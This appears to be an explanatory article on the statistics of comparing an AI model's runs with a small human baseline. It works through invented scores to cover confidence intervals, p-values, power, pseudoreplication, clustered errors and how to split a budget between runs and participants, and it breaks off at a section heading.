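# Comparing an AI model with a small group of people: statistical tests and reporting when runs and participants are few

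## What a comparison of a few runs with a few people can and cannot show

Researchers often assess an AI model by giving it and a group of people the same test or task. The people's scores form the human baseline, and the researchers report that the model is worse than people, better, or "human-level". Many of these comparisons use only a handful of participants and a handful of model runs, where a run is one complete attempt started afresh. With so few scores, either side can come out ahead by luck alone. Statistical methods can estimate how large a gap luck could plausibly produce, but some of the most familiar ones assume far more data than these studies have. The human baseline is usually flawed as well. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 baselines and found that their methods were not rigorous enough or documented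 well enough.

### Why the samples are small

Human attempts usually cost more than model runs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experienced researchers for eight tasks, enough for at least two per task. They paid each researcher to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. Each attempt could then take up to 40 hours of computing on an H100 (an Nvidia chip for AI work) or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever ran out first. A run by the best model cost about one-thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

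Even less expensive runs can take a lot of compute or time. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model six runs on each of eight tasks, for a total of 48 runs and up to 1,920 chip-hours per model. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build working AI agents for business tasks. They allowed up to three hours per build in their own test set-up and stopped at three builds per task.

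Some evaluators leave out human participants because of the cost. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research and organise material from the web, includes no controlled human baseline. It estimates three hours of human work per task, so one person on each of 110 tasks would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour. Eight people per task would cost $39,600, and lawyers or machine-learning researchers would cost more than $15 an hour. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark that bankers, consultants and lawyers helped to write, experts new to the tasks attempted only 96 of them, a fifth of the set, at an average of 1.37 hours each. Their attempts were a check on whether the tasks worked, not a human baseline. Groups can be larger when each person costs less. *CentaurEval* (2025), a study of people coding together with AI, paid 45 expert participants about $40 each, or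 $1,800 in all.

### Thirteen invented scores

Suppose eight people take a 20-item test, one point per item, and a model takes the same test five times.

| | Scores | Number | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18 | 8 | 11.5 | 3.89 | 1.38 |
| Model runs | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 5 | 14 | 1.58 | 0.71 |

The model's average score is 2.5 points higher than the participants'. But the best participant beat every run, and the model's worst run tied with the fourth-best participant.

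Each row is a *sample*, a few scores out of the many that were possible. The evaluator wants to know the "true" averages, which are the averages over everyone who could have taken the test and every run the model could have made, but has only thirteen scores to estimate them from.

The *standard deviation* describes how widely individual scores spread around their mean. For the participants, the squared differences between each score and the mean of 11.5 add up to 106. Dividing by 7, one less than the number of scores, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3.89 points. For the model, the squared differences add up to 10, dividing by 4 gives 2.5, and the square root is 1.58 points. The participants' scores vary much more than the scores from the model's runs.

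The *standard error* measures how far the average of a sample of a given size typically falls from the true average. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, so halving it takes four times as many participants.

For the gap between two groups, the two uncertainties combine. As long as the samples are independent, their squared standard errors add. With s for a standard deviation, n for a number of scores, and M and H for model and humans:

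standard error of the difference = √(s_M²/n_M + s_H²/n_H)

The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(2.5/5 + 15.14/8) = √(0.50 + 1.89) = 1.55 points. The participants account for nearly four-fifths of the sum under the root.

A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated from the standard error. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives −0.5 to 5.5 points. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and suits large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals of this kind are usually too narrow. With thirteen scores, the standard deviations are themselves rough estimates. Using a t-distribution accounts for this by raising the multiplier to about 2.23, which widens the interval to −0.9 to 5.9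 points.

A 95% confidence level means that if evaluators repeated the whole study many times with new people and new runs, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference, provided the method's assumptions held. Nobody can tell from one interval alone whether it contains the true difference.

The *effect size* is how large the difference is, here 2.5 points on the test. To compare across tests, researchers often divide the difference by a standard deviation, and the result depends on which one they use. The difference here is 0.64 of the participants' standard deviation but 0.77 of a pooled standard deviation, which combines the two groups. A reader given only "0.77" can't tell which one was used.

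### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

The usual test starts from the *null hypothesis* that the model and the participants have the same true average. The observed gap of 2.5 points is 1.62 standard errors from zero. The *p-value* is 0.14, which means that if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were correct, about 14% of repeated studies would produce a result at least that many standard errors from zero, in either direction.

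The *significance level* is a cut-off the evaluator fixes before seeing the data, usually 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true and the assumptions hold, a test at this level wrongly rejects it in 5% of studies over the long run. Since 0.14 is above 0.05, this gap is "not significant". There is nothing special about 0.05. *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, by Wasserstein and Lazar, opens with an exchange in which the statistician George Cobb asked why colleges teach it. He answered that they teach it because journals and researchers still use it, and that researchers use it because they were taught it in college.

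*Power* is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a difference of some stated size really exists. Suppose the evaluator had decided beforehand that a 3-point gap would matter. If the standard deviations in the table are the true ones, this design has a power of roughly 40%, so it would miss such a gap more often than it found it. To reach 80%, a common target, the true gap would have to be about 4.8 points, almost a quarter of the test. Power is useful for planning, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that computing it afterwards from the observed data only restates the p-value in a less readable form.

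Their paper also stresses that the phrase "all the test's other assumptions" covers a lot. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if every assumption were true, but it doesn't identify which one is false, because the calculation is the same whichever it is. The two averages may really differ, or perhaps the eight participants were tired, or someone tried several analyses and kept the most striking result.

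### What a p-value is not

The American Statistical Association (ASA) rarely issues statements on a single statistical method, but in 2016 it issued one on p-values because they were so often misused. Three of its warnings apply directly to small comparisons.

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.14 therefore doesn't mean there is a 14% chance that the model and the people are equally good. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* (Born, 2019) gives a contrived counterexample. An observation has a p-value below 0.01 under the null hypothesis, but it is one-eighth as likely under the only rival hypothesis as under the null. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the null hypothesis a probability of 89%, even though the conventional test rejects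 it.

Training does not reliably prevent this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret these results. In one of those studies, 80% of the participants who taught research methods accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant result.

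A p-value also does not measure the size of a gap. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3 units. With a standard error of 2 the p-value is 0.13, and with a standard error of 1 it is 0.003, because the second estimate is more precise. In an evaluation, precision depends heavily on how many people the budget covered, so a huge advantage over four participants can have a larger p-value than a trivial advantage over four hundred. Wasserstein and Lazar likewise note that a large effect may have an unimpressive p-value when the sample is small.

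The ASA's remaining warning is that a conclusion does not switch between true and false when the p-value crosses a cut-off such as 0.05. Its statement describes a p-value near 0.05, taken by itself, as only weak evidence against the null hypothesis. In the invented data, holding the spreads fixed, a gap of about 3.3 points would give p = 0.06 and a gap of about 3.65 would give p = 0.04. Two more correct answers among the hundred questions the model answered over its five runs would be enough to move from the first gap to the second. That is too small a difference to justify changing the conclusion from "no better than people" to "better than people".

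In a blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Andrew Gelman says he thinks the familiar complaint about treating those two p-values differently badly understates the problem. He compares p = 0.2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which most would call strong. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two repetitions of the same experiment, the difference between them would have a standard error √2 times as large as either estimate's. The two results would then be only 1.1 standard errors apart, a difference that often arises by chance.

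The mistake becomes serious once an evaluation includes more than one model. If the example included a second model whose five runs each scored one point higher (13, 14, 15, 16 and 17), that model would lead the participants by 3.5 points (p = 0.047). Its lead over the original model would be one point, with a standard error of one point (p = 0.35), which is very weak evidence that the two models differ. Yet a leaderboard could accurately list the second model as significantly better than people and the original as not significantly better, and most readers would conclude that the second model is better than the original.

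The standard treatment of this error is a 2006 paper by Gelman and Hal Stern, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Born uses their numbers in class, presenting them as the effects of two drugs. One drug has an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10 (p = 0.012), and the other has an effect of 10 with the same standard error (p = 0.32). The difference between the drugs is 15 with a standard error of 14 (p = 0.29), yet most students vote that the first drug is significantly better. A study asking which of two models is better should therefore test the difference between the models, because a p-value for either model against the participants does not test that difference.

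### When the gap is not significant

A gap can be non-significant because the true difference is small or because there are too few data to reveal a large one, and the p-value alone cannot separate these explanations. In the invented data, the observed gap is 2.5 points, and the p-value for a true gap of zero is 0.14. A true gap of 5 points has exactly the same p-value because it is equally far from 2.5, so these scores are as compatible with the model being 5 points ahead of people as with the two being level. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a medical trial whose investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, enrolled 100, found no significant difference and declared the two treatments equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart. A narrow interval around zero would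 point to a small difference, whereas the wide interval in the invented data, −0.9 to 5.9 points on a 20-item test, mostly reflects a shortage of data. A claim that the model and the people are the same needs its own test, against a margin fixed in advance.

Reporting a confidence interval also changes how readers interpret a result. In work with Australian university students, reviewed by Lytsy and colleagues, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw results as confidence intervals.

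## Deciding what is being compared and what counts as one observation

In the invented data, the 2.5-point gap between the two averages has a p-value of 0.14 if each of the five runs and eight people counts as one observation. If each answer to a question counts as one observation instead, the same thirteen test papers give a p-value of about 0.04. Which count is right depends on what the study is meant to estimate.

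### What "better than people" could mean

A claim that a model is better than people could refer to at least three quantities, and they can disagree.

| Question | Quantity to estimate | In the invented data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the model's average beat the average person? | Average over all possible runs, minus the average over everyone in the population | 2.5 points ahead |
| Does it beat a typical expert? | Average over all possible runs, minus the average (or median) over people who meet a stated standard | 1 point behind, if the experts are the participants who scored 12, 15 and 18 |
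| Does one use of it beat one person? | Chance that a random run outscores a random person | 28 of 40 pairings won, 3 tied, 9 lost |

In this example, three of the eight participants do this kind of work for a living. The model scores above the average for the whole group but below the average for these three experts. The comparison with the experts is less precise (a standard error of 1.87 points instead of 1.55) because it includes only three people. The evaluator has to define an expert before seeing any scores, since dropping low scorers afterwards would raise the human average. Even a large study can't show how the model compares with experts if it recruits only students.

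The model's chance of winning a single pairing matters to someone who will use the model once instead of asking one person. That chance can favor one side when the averages favor the other. If six of eight people scored 15 and the other two scored 3, their average would be 12. A model that always scored 14 would beat that average but score lower than six of the eight people. The 40 pairings in the table reuse the same thirteen scores, so they are not 40 separate observations.

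### Runs and people vary for different reasons

In the invented data, the standard deviation is 1.58 points between runs and 3.89 between people. Runs differ because a model chooses its words partly at random, so five runs are five samples from one system. People differ mainly in what they know and can do. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) accepts that separate replies to the same prompt may be independent draws from that model's range of outputs, but they are not independent in the way that different people are. Lin gives the example of an analysis that mistakenly treats 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 participants and so produces confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

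More runs therefore improve only the description of that model. With unlimited runs, the evaluator would know the model's true average exactly, but the standard error of the gap would fall only from 1.55 to 1.38 points, because the remaining error comes from sampling only eight participants. If both averages stayed the same, p would still be about 0.11.

Runs of one model also don't support claims about other models. Milička (2024) argues in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that repeated prompts justify conclusions only about that model, with the same settings and similar prompts. Testing four models probably gives fewer than four independent observations of "AI models", because developers train them on similar data and sometimes on the output of older models.

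Unlike a model, a participant can't be rerun to collect fresh, independent answers, because people can't completely forget their previous thoughts (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). A participant's single score therefore mixes skill with luck on the day. This isn't a problem when estimating the average person's score, but it means the 3.89 points reflect luck as well as differences in skill.

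Some evaluators run the model at *temperature 0*, a setting that makes it take the most probable next word every time. The spread between runs may then be close to zero, but it isn't always exactly zero. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, changes to the provider's infrastructure and unannounced model updates as reasons outputs still vary. Lin also warns that some custom software stores and reuses replies, in which case identical runs are copies of one reply.

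If all five runs had scored 14 with identical answers, the model's 100 answers would be the same 20 answers counted five times. The model's standard error would be zero, so all the remaining uncertainty would come from the people, and p would again be about 0.11.

A small spread also doesn't make the score more accurate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and shows why with a true/false test. In the example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions, so its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its likelier answer. It then gets a question right whenever its chance was above one half, which is the case for three quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%. Lowering the temperature has raised the score by 8 points and made the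 variance between questions about five times as large. To learn how the model performs in ordinary use, an evaluator should test it at the setting people ordinarily use.

### Counting answers instead of people and runs

The model got 70 of 100 answers right over its five runs, and the participants got 92 of 160 right. If each answer counts as one observation, a standard test comparing 70% with 57.5% gives p = 0.043, which many researchers would report as significant. If each run and each participant counts as one observation, p = 0.14. The gap is 12.5 percentage points either way, but the standard error rises from 6.2 points to 7.7.

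The smaller standard error is wrong because the test behind it assumes that all answers are independent and have the same chance of being right. If that were true of the 160 human answers, the participants' totals would have a standard deviation of about √(20 × 0.575 × 0.425) = 2.21 points. The actual standard deviation is 3.89, with one participant getting 6 questions right and another getting 18, so answers from the same person are more alike than answers from different people. The variance of the totals is 3.1 times what the test assumes, which means the 160 answers contain about as much information about people in general as 52 independent answers would.

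With spreads like these, the test on pooled answers would reject a true null hypothesis in about 12% of studies instead of 5%. Extra model runs make the error worse. With unlimited runs and the same averages, pooling would give a p-value of roughly 0.001, but the correct p-value would still be 0.11.

(The model's totals spread slightly less than the pooled test assumes, 1.58 points against 2.05. That is to be expected when every run contains the same questions, because questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong add little variation. Here the damage is all on the human side.)

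Biologists call this error *pseudoreplication*. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes it as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In his example, an experimenter takes ten measurements from each of two rats, drawn from a population whose true average is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true average, and a p-value below one in a million. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives an interval of −46 to 119 and p = 0.29. The much wider interval is the right one, because two rats provide almost no information about rats in general, and measuring the same two more often wouldn't change that.

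The error is common among trained scientists. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) examined a random sample of published experiments in which researchers treated parent animals and measured the offspring. It found pseudoreplication in 46% of the experiments, while 22% counted observations correctly. The remaining 32% were reported in too little detail to tell.

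Lin's workflow applies the same reasoning to language models by distinguishing three meanings of "one observation". The *unit of observation* is a single response to a single item in a single session. The *experimental unit* is the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. The *unit of analysis* is the level at which the researcher draws the conclusion. The experimental unit is the model when a study compares several models, the prompt condition when it varies the wording given to one model, and the run when it repeats the same test on one model.

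The claim in the invented data is about this model and people like these eight, so the units are runs and participants. For the broader claim that AI models outperform people, the AI side would have a single observation, however many times the model ran. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, notes that this kind of miscount can attach a conclusion to the wrong population as well as inflate false positives. Similarly, if a hundred readers rate one essay by a model, they produce a precise rating of that essay, but it is still only one observation of the model's writing.

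### Dependence within a session

If a model answers all twenty questions in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in its context (the text it works from) and can influence later ones. Counting the whole run as one observation accounts for this dependence, provided each run starts in a new conversation. The problem becomes serious when an evaluator has only one or two sessions and analyses the steps within them.

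*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this dependence can be in AI agents that completed ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, with 16 to 200 trials per session. An agent keeps a history of its actions in its context and easily falls into repeating itself. The study measured this with *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between the result of one trial and the result of the next. The median was near zero, but in the worst tenth of cases it was 0.75 or more. The autocorrelation exceeded 0.3 in 23.5% of the study's tests on proportions, compared with 1.6% for a script that pressed random keys.

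For one type of test they replaced the number of trials, n, with an *effective sample size*, where ρ is the autocorrelation:

effective n = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

At ρ = 0.75, a session of 100 trials counts as about 14. They also used a *block bootstrap*, which repeatedly rebuilds the session from short stretches of consecutive trials, so that neighbouring trials stay together. Redoing 920 tests this way changed 5.5% of the grades but didn't change the ranking of models, so their conclusions mostly didn't depend on the correction. Individual tests could still be badly off. For comparisons between two conditions within a session, the original p-values were typically less than half as large as they should have been. Neither method can distinguish an agent that repeats itself from one that is gradually learning.

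Even a perfect correction within a session does not account for differences between sessions. Each of the four models did each task ten times. In 28 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the model's score for reproducing human behaviour patterns was zero in some sessions and above zero in others. For a claim about the model, each session therefore still counts as one observation.

### Tasks are a sample too

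The p-value of 0.14 is calculated with the twenty questions held fixed, which is fine if the claim is only about this test. Wang mentions driving tests with published questions and specific open problems in mathematics as cases where only the listed questions matter. More often, the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about a skill. The questions are then a sample of the tasks that require it, and a different twenty could have produced a different gap.

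This uncertainty remains even if the model never varies. Wang imagines two models that each give the same answer whenever a question is repeated, and that get 50 and 52 right on 100 true/false questions. Each score would typically move by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang separates the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to variation in repeated answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions, unlimited repetition removes only two thirds of the variance.

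When the model and the people all do the same tasks, the evaluator can *pair* by task. For each question, the evaluator subtracts the share of participants who got it right from the share of runs that did. A question that all five runs and two of the eight people got right gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and one that a single run and six people got right gives 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55. The average of the twenty differences is the same gap of 0.125, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √20. If that standard deviation were 0.40, the standard error would be 0.089, or 1.8 points on the twenty-question test.

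Pairing helps because a question that is hard for everyone lowers both shares, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Pairing halves the variance of the difference under Miller's formula when the two sets of question scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. Wang estimates that two typical models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing and by 8 with it. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4. These estimates are for comparisons between language models. Question scores may be less correlated between people and models, in which case pairing would help less.

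There is a catch when the people are few. The same eight participants answered every question, so if the evaluator happened to recruit a strong group, all twenty differences shift together and the spread between them gives no sign of it. An analysis by question supports conclusions about new questions put to these eight people, while an analysis by participant supports conclusions about new people taking this test. A claim that covers new people and new questions has to include both uncertainties, roughly as follows:

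variance of the gap ≈ V(people)/8 + V(runs)/5 + V(tasks)/20 + noise in single answers

V(people) is how much people differ in skill, V(runs) is how much whole runs differ in quality, and V(tasks) is how much the true gap differs from one task to another. Each term shrinks only when its own count, of people, runs or tasks, grows. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, each model made 48 runs on only 8 tasks, so for a claim about research judgement in general, the sample size is closer to 8 than to 48.

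### Adjusting for clusters, and when there are too few

The simplest way to count each participant and each run as one observation is to average their answers into a single score each. This discards information about variation within each participant or run, but Lin calls it a sound first choice when that variation is not of interest. If every participant and run contributes the same number of answers, the results match those of more elaborate models.

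*Clustered standard errors* keep the individual answers but allow for the resemblance between those in the same group, or cluster. The calculation adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

For the participants, each cluster's total deviation is that person's score minus 11.5. The squares of these deviations add up to 106, so the clustered standard error is √106/160, or 0.064. The ordinary formula, which doesn't account for who gave which answer, gives 0.039. When Miller evaluated models on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it was only 1.1 times as large.

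The clustered formula underestimates the standard error when there are few clusters, because it in effect divides by the number of clusters instead of by one less than that number. Averaging the eight totals gave a standard error of 1.38 points, or 0.069 as a proportion, so the clustered formula's 0.064 is about 6% too small. With three clusters, the shortfall would be 18%. Using the large-sample multiplier of 1.96 instead of about 2.36, the correct value for eight participants, narrows the interval further.

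Lin warns that clustered methods can be unreliable with fewer than roughly 20 clusters, though the exact number depends on the data, and recommends checking the results with bias-corrected versions. With fewer than five independent models, Lin considers every clustered method highly unreliable and would treat the results as essentially descriptive.

The evaluator also has to choose the right level at which to cluster standard errors. de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar (2024), in *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors*, studied experiments that assign treatment within matched pairs. When there is no effect, a common analysis that clusters by individual unit can report one up to 16.5% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Clustering by pair corrects this error rate. By the same logic, a comparison paired by task should keep all the data from a task in one cluster.

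A *mixed model* (a statistical model, not an AI one) handles people and tasks together. For participant or run i on task j:

score = human average + gap (for model runs only) + aᵢ + bⱼ + noise

Here aᵢ is how far that person or run lies above or below its group's average, and bⱼ is how easy the task is. The software treats both as *random effects*, meaning draws from a wider population whose spread it estimates from the data. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) uses this structure to compare people with language models, with random effects for participants and test items. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) has no human group in its equation, but it considers one version with random effects for moral dilemmas and repeated runs.

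The equation above assumes that runs of the AI model vary as much as people do, which is plainly false in the invented data. The analyst should give runs and people separate variances, as Welch's test does for simple totals. Because the model and the people do the same tasks, bⱼ cancels out of the gap between them. For the standard error to account for new tasks, the equation needs another term, a *random slope*, that lets the gap differ between tasks.

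Small studies often can't support the extra terms. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation by language models, reports trying two more complex structures that let effects differ by model. Both gave *singular fits*, where the software estimates a variance as zero or a correlation as perfect, usually because there is too little data. The published analysis uses a simpler equation.

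Even a large table of results can lack repeated measurements. *DEPART* (2026) covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, but has only one score for each combination, so the analysis can't separate a model's particular weakness on one benchmark in one language from random noise. Likewise, when an evaluation includes only one attempt per task, readers can't tell whether a failure reflects a lasting weakness or bad luck.

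With three tasks, even the plain paired analysis has only three differences, and their average must be 4.3 standard errors from zero to reach p < 0.05. It is better to report the difference on each task and limit the claim to those three tasks.

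## Choosing how many runs and participants to collect

With eight participants and five runs, as in the invented data, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 4.8 points on a 20-item test. Smaller gaps are more likely to be missed, mostly because there are so few participants, so adding runs would help little.

### The gap a design can detect

The simplest case has the same number of runs and participants, n, and the same standard deviation, s, on both sides. The standard error of the gap is then s√(2/n). In large samples, a two-sided test at 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would exceed that cut-off only half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal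 curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre:

detectable gap ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives about 16s²/gap² observations per side. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the sample.

This is too optimistic for small samples, because the evaluator has to estimate s from the same few scores. With five scores per side, the cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.31 standard errors. The estimate of s also varies from study to study, and allowing for that as well, the true gap must be about 3.20 standard errors instead of 2.80. One standard error is 0.63 standard deviations here, so the gap must be about 2.0 standard deviations.

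| Runs and participants, each | True gap needed for 80% power | Smallest observed gap that is significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.1 standard deviations | 2.27 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If people's scores follow a normal curve, a model two standard deviations above the human average outscores about 98% of people. Five runs and five participants can confirm a gap that large, but they will usually miss smaller ones.

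These figures are for t-tests. With very few scores, rank and permutation tests can't produce a p-value below 0.05. Showing that a model and people are about equal tends to take larger samples than showing that they differ.

### Why extra runs can't replace participants

Extra runs shrink only the runs' share of the squared standard error, which in the invented data is already the smaller one.

| Runs | Participants | Standard error | Gap detectable with 80% power |
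| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 1.55 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 8 | 1.46 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 8 | 1.38 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.20 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 16 | 1.09 | 3.2 |

Adding eight participants would improve the study far more than adding unlimited runs. To detect a 3-point gap, the evaluator would need about 31 participants with five runs, or about 19 with ten runs. With fewer than about 16 participants, no number of runs would be enough.

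Repeating the easy part of a measurement adds little precision when most of the variance comes from another part. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) asked twelve software engineers to improve a scaffold, the program that surrounds a model and lets it act as an agent. They tested each engineer's version three times, and differences between engineers accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. By their variance estimates, testing each version an unlimited number of times would have lowered the standard error of the difference between their two groups of six only from 4.33 to 4.21 points.

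Repeats do help when measurement is the main source of noise. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) analyses 27 independent attempts by models to improve the software around them, a design that could detect an average change of about 6.4 to 6.7 points. Unlimited testing would lower the detectable change only to 5.9 points if repeated tests of the same version have a standard deviation of about 4 points, but to 2.1 if that standard deviation is 8. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether results vary more between attempts or between repeated tests of the same version before adding repeats.

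### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a run costs c_M and a participant costs c_H. One more run lowers the squared standard error by about s_M²/n_M², so each dollar spent on runs lowers it by s_M²/(c_M n_M²). The figure for people is s_H²/(c_H n_H²). If one figure is larger, moving money to that side improves the study. The best split is where they are equal, which gives:

n_M/n_H = (s_M/s_H) × √(c_H/c_M)

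If the spreads are equal, the best number of runs per participant is the square root of the participant-to-run cost ratio, a rule that *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Pentico. For example, if a participant costs a hundred times as much as a run, the rule gives ten runs per participant.

In the invented data, the runs' standard deviation is 0.41 times the participants'. If a participant costs $60 and a run costs $2, roughly the ratio Jaffe and Sherburn reported for their best model, the formula gives 0.41 × √30, or about 2.2 runs per participant. On a budget of $1,000, only about $70 should go to runs.

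| Split of $1,000 | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 15 participants, 50 runs | 1.03 points |
| 16 participants, 20 runs | 1.04 |
| 16 participants, 16 runs | 1.05 |
| 8 participants, 260 runs | 1.38 |

The first three rows are nearly equally good, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the costs or spreads precisely. Dividing the money equally between people and runs, as in the last row, wastes almost half of it.

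The formula treats the standard deviations as known, so it slightly understates the value of adding participants when there are few. The first split has the smallest standard error, but the second can detect a slightly smaller gap (3.06 points against 3.08) because sixteen people give a better estimate of the human standard deviation. *Optimal contrast analysis with heterogeneous variances and budget concerns* reports that a numerical search based on Welch's test performs better than the normal approximation followed by rounding. For a small study, this search only requires calculating the power of a few whole-number designs near the formula's answer.

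### How much runs vary in practice

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst runs of one combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

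The listed run counts come from the large-sample formula, so the smallest ones can be too low. For a 5-point difference at the same standard deviation, the list gives two runs per agent, but a t-test that estimates the standard deviation from those runs needs three. For some larger differences it gives a single run, which can work only if the standard deviation is already known from earlier runs, because one run can't provide an estimate.

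Averaging over 500 tasks also hides much of the variation that someone with a single task would see. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and scored each program by how often it ranked a late flight above an on-time one. Among the runs that followed the task's data rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. The highest and lowest pairing averages differed by only 0.0095.

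They then compared every possible three-run average from one pairing with every one from another pairing on the same model. The weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of these comparisons, depending on the pairings. Distinguishing the most different agents on the same model would take roughly 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. Moving to a larger model produced a clearer gain, more than seven standard errors from zero, but comparing one run of each still put the smaller model ahead 28% of the time. They point out that these calculations use gaps they had already observed, which makes the required numbers of runs too low. They advise making a new comparison large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change a decision.

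Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, studied methods that repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions, stored memories or code to improve it. A run here means using the whole method from the start and then testing the agent it produces. Across 171 results in nine papers, the new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and none of those results came with an estimate of variance. From 1,030 runs of their own, they calculated how many runs of each method would be needed to detect a typical lead, along with the lower and upper quartiles of the published leads:

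| Benchmark | 1.2-point lead | 3.4-point lead | 6.6-point lead | 3.4-point lead, testing each agent many times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the noise comes from testing, so testing the same agent repeatedly cuts the number of runs needed from 23 to about 3. On ALFWorld, the agents differ more from one run of the method to the next, and nine runs are still needed. When Zeng and colleagues ranked four methods on Terminal-Bench from one run of each, they picked the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

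Some systems vary less between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and software tools, reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two models over three complete repeats. Running the same system twice is an easy way to see how large the noise is. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis on 624 patients, did something close to this by removing components that operate only after the system has ranked its diagnoses. The removals couldn't change the ranking, but the score still moved by up to 2.4 points (p = 0.063). Someone who didn't know how the system worked might have concluded that one of those components was harmful.

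These figures describe only AI systems. A comparison with people must also include human variation, which is far larger in the invented data.

### What a pilot study can supply

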